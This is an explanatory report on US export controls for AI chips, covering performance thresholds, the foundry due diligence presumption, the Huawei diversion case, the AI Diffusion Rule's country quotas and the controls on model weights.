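# Export controls that decide where AI chips go and who may use them

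## How a government can decide where AI chips go

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get its government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to AI chips (also called accelerators or GPUs), the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The first aim was to keep the most powerful chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which are part of its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules restrict access to compute, the computing power that chips supply, whether the user owns the chips or rents them. BIS has rewritten the rules repeatedly, but every version uses the same few mechanisms.

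### The supply chain as a control point

Most of what goes into an AI model is hard to stop at a border. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Many people believe it did so partly by learning from OpenAI's work. Compute is easier to hold back because it is physical and comes through a narrow, specialized supply chain, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). The computer scientist Samar Ansari adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that large training runs draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, and that regulators can count the operations a chip performs.

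A few firms dominate each stage of the AI chip supply chain, so a government with authority over those at any one stage can affect nearly every buyer in the world. Nvidia's chips supplied 67 percent of the world's AI compute capacity in late 2025, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which draws on Stanford University's AI Index. All other companies, including China's Huawei, supplied the remaining 4 percent. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their chips but leave the manufacturing to contractors, and almost all leading-edge chips are made in a few plants, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan. These plants depend on machines from five main suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands.

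A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, needs a cluster of many thousands of chips, with the building and electricity to match, and a purchase of that size is much harder to hide than a few chips. Ansari reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. But CNAS cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach any given level of capability halves every eight months, which reduces it to an eighth after two years. Together, the two rates suggest that chip controls can keep a country behind the frontier for a while but are a poor way to deny it a particular capability permanently. In the American Action Forum's view, Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War similarly delayed the bloc's technology but did not prevent it.

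### How American rules reach chips made abroad

BIS claims authority over an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Vietnam, even if the chip never enters the United States. It does so under the foreign-direct product rules in the EAR. The rule for AI chips, as of the November 2024 text of BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, works in steps.

The starting point is how the chip came to exist. It qualifies if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology. Testing equipment counts as essential, and the machine may have come from a factory outside the United States. Given who makes the tools, it is hard to see how a leading-edge plant could fall outside this definition. Next, the chip has to appear on the list of controlled computing items. Finally,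 someone in the transaction must have "knowledge" that the chip is going to one of certain groups of countries, or to a company from a restricted country, wherever that company happens to be. (Restricted countries here means Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the EAR list as Country Group D:5. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are among them.)

A chip that meets all these conditions is "subject to the EAR". This means that American rules apply to it, but whether the seller needs a license depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. It may be required for a first export, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer between two companies within the same foreign country, such as a resale in Hanoi.

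### Measuring a chip

To say which chips need a license, BIS needs a measure of power that manufacturers cannot easily argue with. It uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, added up over all the processing units on the chip. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. By industry convention it counts as two operations, hence the 2. Data sheets normally show the doubled figure already, so in practice one takes the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

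989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different precision. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits scores 4,800 either way. If the scores at different precisions differ, BIS uses the highest. The 989 figure is for "dense" matrices. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for matrices with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but BIS disregards that rate.

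TPP does not measure memory, which often limits how fast a model runs. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. So when BIS loosened its policy toward China in January 2026, it capped both TPP, at 21,000, and memory bandwidth.

An H100-equivalent is the compute that one H100 supplies. The number of H100-equivalents in a mixed collection of chips is their total TPP divided by 15,800. A thousand chips, each exactly at the 4,800 TPP threshold, come to about 300 H100-equivalents. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, close to the 750 that TechCrunch calculated, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The unit measures only peak arithmetic, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ a good deal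 in what they can train.

### What happens to an application

BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application, under what is called its license review policy. The three main versions of this policy all appear in *Regional stability*, the relevant section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the license and needs a reason to refuse. The seller has to file paperwork and wait but can plan on the sale, and the government gets a record of who is buying what. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its case should be an exception. Few customers will hold an order open on those terms, so the effect is close to a ban. In case-by-case review, BIS presumes neither answer, and a lot depends on what the applicant can document. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced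 Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, but kept the license requirement.

Outsiders can't easily tell how closely licensing decisions follow the announced policy. After the 2022 rule, one commenter asked BIS to include pending applications and those returned without action in any licensing data it released. BIS replied that the law requires it to withhold certain categories of licensing information, with limited exceptions. An agency can also delay a sale by leaving the application undecided, whatever the presumption.

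The review policy depends on who the buyer is as well as where the chips are going. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed approval for applications to send chips to, for example, Saudi Arabia, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a restricted country, in which case BIS presumed denial. Under this headquarters test, a data center in Singapore faces a presumption of denial if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, while a Singaporean-owned data center next door seeking the same chips does not. After exporters asked whether the test still applied, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did.

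The test prevents a Chinese company from getting around the controls simply by putting its servers outside China. But it depends only on ownership, so a Malaysian-owned data center with only Chinese customers passes. It also relies on the seller finding out who the ultimate parent is, which a buyer with something to hide will try to make difficult.

### A buyer nobody has heard of

Suppose a company called Newco registers in Malaysia, lists two local residents as its shareholders, and six weeks later orders 2,000 of Nvidia's best chips. It may be an honest start-up with a rich backer, or a front for someone in Shenzhen. US officials have no opinion of Newco because they have never come across it.

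A government can control exports by publishing a list of restricted buyers. The American version is the Entity List, which names companies that may not receive certain goods without a license. A newly registered company is not on the list, so the seller can ship to it unless something else about the order looks wrong. If the company is a front, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to discover this, assemble the evidence and add the name. By then the chips have arrived, and the owners can register another company.

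The opposite approach is default-deny, under which the government refuses access unless it has specifically authorized it. The seller cannot ship to Newco until BIS agrees, and Newco has to supply information about itself because a lack of information now counts against it. Even an honest Newco is delayed, and it may lose its financing while it waits. BIS must read every application, including the great majority that raise no concern. The main risk is therefore holding up legitimate buyers, rather than letting the wrong ones through as a list can, and the delays become severe if BIS has too few staff.

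Default-deny is compatible with any review policy. Where BIS presumes approval, Newco will probably get its chips, but the seller must still get a license first.

American rules combine the two approaches, and the mix changes over time. In October 2026, Newco's order needed no license as long as its owners really were Malaysian. Since November 19 it has needed one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this is because BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to the destinations that require a license. A worldwide license requirement had existed on paper since January 2025, along with a system of national quotas, but BIS never enforced the requirement against buyers like Newco and has now replaced it with narrower ones.

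### New chips, installed chips and rented chips

A government can regulate shipments of new chips, chips already installed, or the use of chips over a network. Export controls developed around shipments because each shipment is a single event with a seller, a buyer and a customs form.

Stopping new shipments does not affect chips that arrived before the rule or in spite of it, and those chips keep working for years. In May 2026, for example, BIS guidance confirmed that sellers needed a license to supply Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, but allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. BIS defined its January 2025 quotas as ceilings on each country's installed base, but they were to count only licensed shipments from 2025 onward, which left out chips from earlier years. Controlling chips already in place would require other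 measures, such as inspections or reports of each chip's location. Ansari argues that existing controls presuppose an ability to check end use after the sale and to detect diversion (the movement of a chip to a place or user its export did not authorize), but provide no means of doing either.

Companies can also get around limits on chip shipments by renting computing capacity abroad. A company in Shanghai, for example, can rent time on a cluster in Johor without receiving a chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS advised for years that such services fell outside the EAR, because the provider was not shipping any commodity, software or technology to the user. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them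 in nearby countries, and several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this. The November 2026 rule explicitly restricts such rentals. It also covers some chips already installed abroad, whose owners may need a new authorization if they start renting them on a large scale to companies from restricted countries.

A rule on use alone would also leave a gap, because a company that can no longer rent chips has more reason to buy them, legally or not. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) expect demand to shift in both directions between renting and buying. If H200s become easy to buy in China, Chinese companies may want less rented American compute, because owning hardware is often cheaper and no foreign government can cut it off at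 short notice. If renting gets harder while somewhat older chips remain available, more demand shifts to buying hardware, some of it from smugglers.

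## Denial to China, from the 2022 rule to the foundry presumption

The first AI chip rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on October 7, 2022, applied mainly to China. Sellers needed a license to send the most powerful chips there, which BIS would deny by default, though it would consider applications from American and allied companies operating in China case by case. The rule also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. BIS later wrote in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* that the rule was meant to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips, chiefly because of their military uses.

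American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies, but the 2022 rule had a more ambitious aim. Shortly before it came out, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected the old standard and said that in logic and memory chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, 2022). A fixed performance limit suits this aim because the gap between what China may buy and what everyone else may buy widens with each new generation of chips.

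### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The 2022 rule had two thresholds, and a chip needed a license only if it reached both. One was a score of 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale. The other was 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS evidently set the thresholds to cover Nvidia's A100, then the company's main data center chip, which scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

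Interconnect speed matters because developers split a large training run over thousands of chips, which constantly pass each other intermediate results. The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering just one number. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same processing power but an interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's processing power and less than half its interconnect speed. Good engineers can partly work around slow links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that moved data between chips while they were calculating.

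The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later wrote that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its October 2023 rule therefore dropped the interconnect threshold, so a TPP of 4,800 or more was enough on its own to put a data center chip in the most tightly controlled class.

That left another way around the rule. A company could buy many small chips, each below 4,800, and combine them. BIS responded with a second measure, performance density:

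performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic dies, in square millimeters

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. Only dies made on fairly modern processes count toward the area used to calculate density. A small chip with a high density uses the same quality of silicon as a large one, so BIS put chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 in the top class if their density was at least 5.92. It also created a lower class for data center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this lower class a gray zone, in which sellers had to notify BIS before shipping and might then find they needed a license.

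The table applies both sets of thresholds to Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | Interconnect (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Controlled at 2022 thresholds? | Controlled at 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

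Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is about 1 percent below the 2,400 limit, and its density is a little below 3.2, the level at which the rule would have restricted a chip with that TPP. Complying meant giving the H20 85 percent less arithmetic performance than the H100, which the earlier H800 had matched. Nvidia compensated with memory, which the rule didn't limit. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 and reads it faster, so it runs finished models much better than you would expect from its TPP.

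In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China without a license until April 2025, when the government told the company it needed one. Officials relented that summer, and bargaining over conditional sales began.

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement from China to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries.

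### Memory and foreign-made machines

In December 2024 BIS turned to the components of AI chips and the equipment for making them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A Chinese company able to make a decent processor would still need HBM, which at the time came almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. BIS added a category for HBM to its list of controlled chips (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025) and set the threshold low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production.

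BIS also wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. These extended its authority to certain machines made outside the United States and bound for China or particular Chinese plants, to hold back production of advanced chips there.

### How Huawei obtained chips from TSMC

None of these rules fully prevented a Chinese company from having a foundry abroad make AI chips to its own design. A foundry is a contract manufacturer, such as TSMC, that prints many copies of a customer's design, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packager then cuts up the wafer and mounts one or more dies, often with HBM, in a finished chip. The foundry may do the packaging itself or leave it to a specialist called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company).

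A foundry needed a license to deliver dies for a Chinese chip that exceeded the thresholds, but it often had only the customer's word for the chip's performance. In 2023 BIS put 13 Chinese companies involved in developing advanced chips on the Entity List, so that foundries would know to refuse them. It also told foundries to treat any order for a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign and investigate it, whatever the customer claimed about the product's performance.

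By January 2025 BIS had found several faults in this approach. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the thresholds. A customer could order dies just under the limit and have a packager combine them into a far more powerful chip, which the foundry would never see. Even if a foundry did its own packaging, its contract might bar it from examining the customer's design file, and working out performance from such a file is difficult anyway.

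The best-known case involved Huawei, which had been unable to use TSMC since the United States tightened controls on it in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter to BIS (2026) that Sophgo, a Chinese design company, ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which received millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. The quantities are estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company, but Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. According to the letter, TSMC faces a potential penalty of $1 billion.

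BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, after the dies had reached Huawei.

### The foundry presumption, step by step

On January 16, 2025, BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry that doesn't know how powerful a customer's chip is must now assume that the chip exceeds the limit until an authorized party shows otherwise. Previously, the foundry could deliver the chip unless something indicated that it was over the limit.

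The foundry starts with the manufacturing process, which it knows because it runs the process. If the die is a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, the foundry must presume that it belongs to the top class of controlled AI chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the foundry must also presume the chip is meant for data centers. This second presumption matters because the controls normally exempt chips that are not for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. A phone processor would usually qualify, but under the presumption the foundry can't apply the exemption just because the customer says the chip is for a phone.

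The presumption came with a license requirement for delivering such dies to or within any country. The requirement had to apply worldwide because a company ordering for Huawei could register in Singapore or Germany as easily as in China. Covering deliveries within a country matters too, since TSMC may send the dies to a packager in Taiwan.

The foundry can avoid the license requirement by rebutting the presumption, and the 2025 rule let it do so with a statement from either the designer or the packager.

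A foundry may rely on a designer's statement of a chip's TPP and performance density if BIS has vetted the designer and put it on a list of approved designers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese company.

BIS could not vet every honest designer at once, so it also accepted the word of "authorized" designers, which it had not yet examined. These designers had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5 of the EAR, two groups made up mostly of close American partners. They could not be located in a restricted country or have an ultimate parent headquartered in one. They also had to give the foundry information about their orders, which the foundry passed on to BIS in quarterly reports, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS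 Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

For all other designers, the foundry could rely on a transistor count. If the foundry packaged the chip itself outside the restricted countries, it could confirm that the finished product contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. If a specialist company packaged the chip, that company could attest to the count, provided it was on BIS's approved list. For chips without HBM, BIS scheduled the limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

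The count is an approximation: the area of each die times the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter, added up over all the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million. A package with one 300-square-millimeter die therefore comes to about 27 billion transistors and passes:

300 × 90 million = 27 billion

Two such dies in one package have 54 billion transistors and fail the test, so whoever assembles the final chip has to provide the count. The compute die in Huawei's Ascend is considerably larger than 300 square millimeters and would have failed even on its own.

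BIS chose the process and the transistor count because someone other than the customer can check them. A customer can lie about how fast its chip will run, but it can't easily lie to TSMC about which of TSMC's processes it is using.

The rule effectively blocks production by default. It formally governs deliveries, so TSMC may still make any chip, but a foundry is unlikely to make wafers it cannot deliver. In practice, a designer without approval, authorization or an acceptable transistor count therefore needs a license before production starts. A front company can no longer get chips made merely by being unknown to BIS. It can still lie about who owns it, and an "authorized" designer, which BIS has not vetted, has more opportunity to do so than an approved one.

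### An extended deadline and a doubtful legal basis

BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer could keep it only by applying to become an approved designer, and would then lose it 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. A designer that applies on the last day will keep its authorized status until late June 2027, then lose it even if BIS has not decided on its application.

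There was also some doubt about whether the rule was fully in force. It relied on a worldwide license requirement that had first appeared in another January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not say what this meant for foundries. In his letter of August 2026, Moolenaar warned that a foundry might conclude it could again ship dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. As far as the House Select Committee on China knew, TSMC and the other foundries had continued to comply. Moolenaar suggested that BIS either publish guidance confirming the requirement or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers.

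### Who can still rebut the presumption

In November 2026, BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and gave the foundry controls their own legal basis, in the same rule that restricts renting chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foundries and packagers have needed a license since November 19 to deliver any advanced chip in the top controlled class, to any destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

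BIS also stopped accepting transistor counts for designers in many countries. These are the restricted countries, two other groups that BIS regards as security or missile-proliferation risks (D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam and Saudi Arabia), and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exclusion applies if the designer is located in one of these countries or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one, so foundries have to check both.

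| Designer | How a foundry can rebut the presumption since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | The designer states the chip's TPP and performance density |
| Authorized | The same, while the temporary status lasts |
| Neither, with no link to the listed countries | The foundry or an approved packager attests to the transistor count |
| Neither, and located in or owned from a listed country | It can't, so it needs a license |

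Chinese chip designers lose the most. TSMC made Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor, on its 3-nanometer process. The chip has 19 billion transistors, far below the limit of 30 billion. A Chinese company ordering a similar chip today needs a license regardless of the transistor count.

The old route had also been useful for AI. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19. Reuters could not verify how those arrangements worked. These orders may have been legal, because chips under every threshold can still be useful for AI if a company buys enough of them.

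TSMC has told its staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a license, according to two people familiar with its guidance. It will generally limit Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometer processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips use 7 nanometers or less. TSMC is also looking into customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in places such as the United States and Europe.

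The change also affects some U.S. partners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) highlights Israel, which has many chip designers but is in neither of the country groups whose companies can become authorized. Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### The burden on ordinary chips

The industry complains mainly that the presumption covers far more than AI chips. The 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about ten years old, and manufacturers use them to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the November rule would delay shipments to many designers around the world and hurt start-ups in several Asian countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers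 while it checked whether they complied. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), the report gave no figure for the number of shipments or the length of the delay, and TSMC had not confirmed the pause.

Foundries had worked under the 16/14-nanometer presumption for almost two years, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. Chips for phones and cars caused less trouble during that time because most could overcome the presumption based on their transistor count. The new difficulty is for designers that can no longer use transistor count this way and have neither approved nor authorized status.

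South Korean companies worry instead that losing the approved-packager route could hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. An article in the trade newspaper Electronic Times by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the route as a fast track for handling orders from designers in third countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had answered the general complaint about burden when it introduced the presumption. It wrote in 2025 that companies had asked for clearer instructions on checking their customers, and that it was providing "objective, bright-line rules". It included ways to rebut the presumption in order to exclude the "substantial number of low-risk transactions" that would otherwise be caught. That answer has been weaker since November, because BIS has removed the transistor-count route for the designers least likely to qualify for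 another.

BIS's own estimates of the paperwork burden are small. When it extended the deadline in April 2026, it expected the change to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours per designer. It also expected 75 more requests for advisory opinions, at about half an hour each. But BIS did not estimate the effect of the months in which TSMC will not deliver a company's chips, which is likely to hurt a start-up with one product more than the paperwork. Companies can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027, nearly three weeks after the deadline that BIS set in April for authorized designers to apply for approval.

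## The AI Diffusion Rule and its country quotas

The worldwide license requirement behind the foundry presumption came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule's larger purpose was to decide where companies would build frontier-scale computing. It was the most comprehensive attempt by any government to do so, though no company ever had to comply with it.

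Earlier controls covered chips, even in small numbers, going to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added controls on large numbers of chips going anywhere else. The agency reasoned that exporting the means to produce frontier models carries some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is in an allied country, but that the risk is much lower in some countries than in others. It therefore wanted the biggest clusters to be in the safer countries, and the best American models to be stored abroad only under strict security. It also wanted the largest clusters to spread in stages, so that there would be time to understand the dangers of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the hardware was widespread. The rule placed no new restrictions on using the models over the internet.

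### Three groups of countries

The rule required sellers to get a license to send chips in the top controlled class to any country. BIS relaxed this requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* calls Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these countries could keep buying chips for use there without a license. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough compute to train a frontier model.

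Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, where the strict existing policy stayed in place. Tier 2 was the remaining countries, about 150 of them, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS again looked at ownership as well as location. An Indian-owned data center in London could not use the exemption for British companies, so it needed a license, although BIS would presume approval.

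### Fifty thousand H100s per country

Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents

BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its quota, then refuse them. A government could double its quota to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement with the United States. Such agreements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with American ones, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

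The quota was set in TPP, so it allowed fewer chips as chips became more powerful. Nvidia's B200, which was just reaching customers when the rule came out, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the quota would have allowed a country only about 22,000 of them.

BIS wrote that the quota would let Tier 2 countries develop any model short of the frontier. Elsewhere in the rule it put the frontier at 10²⁶ training operations. Suppose a country put its entire quota into one cluster and ran it at 40 percent of peak speed, a typical figure for a large training run:

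50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

So the hardware would have been enough to reach BIS's threshold in two months. The quota would have kept a country behind the frontier only because it was fixed until the end of 2027, while BIS expected leading developers to keep increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year.

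### Ways to get chips outside the quota

Buyers could get chips in several ways without counting against their country's quota. The simplest was an exception for small orders, which let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a license. The buyer had to purchase directly from an exporter, and neither it nor its ultimate parent could be headquartered in a restricted country. The buyer also had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to pass the certificate to BIS.

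For larger amounts, a data center company could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that BIS has examined in advance and that needs no license for each shipment. BIS had opened such a program for data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it in two.

A national validated end user was a company approved for a particular country, with its own ceiling there. The rule set this ceiling at about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, rising to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. A country could have several such companies, but its government first had to reach an arrangement with the United States.

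A universal validated end user needed only one approval to cover its data centers in every country outside Tier 3. Only companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply for this status, and they had to keep most of their compute in Tier 1.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in H100-equivalents | Counted toward the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | About 1,700 a year for each buyer | No |
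| Ordinary license | Whatever remained of the country's 50,000, or 100,000 with an agreement | Yes |
| National validated end user | 40,000 rising to 320,000 for each company | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's own compute | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed demanding conditions for approval in a supplement to the regulations. They included a yearly outside audit against a federal security standard, windowless server rooms, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. A company also had to report twice a year how many controlled chips it had at each site. It had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies, so BIS was using access to Nvidia's chips to push out Huawei's.

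### What an American cloud company could build abroad

A company with universal status could place no more than 25 percent of its compute in countries outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

Take an American cloud company that owns one million H100-equivalents. At least 500,000 have to be in the United States. Up to 250,000 can be in Tier 2 countries, and the most it can put in any one of them, say Malaysia, is:

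1,000,000 × 0.07 = 70,000

That is more than Malaysia's entire quota, and none of it would count toward the quota. To use its full 250,000, the company would have to spread them across at least four Tier 2 countries.

The limits are shares of a company's total computing power, so they grow with the company. To put 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, a company would need about 1.43 million in total. At the limit, every extra chip in Malaysia requires about 13 more elsewhere, many of them in the United States. This favors companies that are already very large. A smaller American cloud company with 50,000 H100-equivalents could use universal status to place only 3,500 in Malaysia.

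The 7 percent limit was less strict than it looks, because national status had no such limit and American companies could apply for it too. At the end of 2026, a Malaysian company with national status could have had 270,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, almost four times the 70,000 allowed there for the American company with a million.

A condition on use perhaps mattered more. Validated companies could not train a frontier model in a Tier 2 country, or rent out compute for a Tier 2 company to train one, without further permission from BIS. They could run finished models there and fine-tune them to a limited extent. So the American company would have used its 70,000 chips in Malaysia to serve customers and kept its frontier training in Tier 1.

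### Model weights

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. Weights may also be easier to steal than a cluster of chips, because a thief can send a copy across the world in moments, and nobody can recall it afterward.

BIS required a license to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and applications to export them outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. But Tier 1 companies could store their weights in Tier 2 countries if they met the security conditions. The control also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on controlled chips.

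The rule exempted published weights, which anyone can download. It also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. So each time someone published a stronger model, BIS would have stopped controlling every unpublished model weaker than that one.

### The case for the rule

BIS justified the rule mainly by the risk of diversion, citing reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. It argued that a worldwide license requirement would let officials examine such orders before the chips shipped and learn who owned large clusters and where they were.

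Later events support this argument. In November 2026, BIS began to require licenses for five countries, including Malaysia, that it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", The Vanguard USA reports. All five had been in Tier 2, so under the Diffusion Rule their large orders would have needed BIS's approval from May 2025, eighteen months earlier. But this supports only the licensing requirement, because BIS could have required licenses for Tier 2 countries without capping how many chips each could have.

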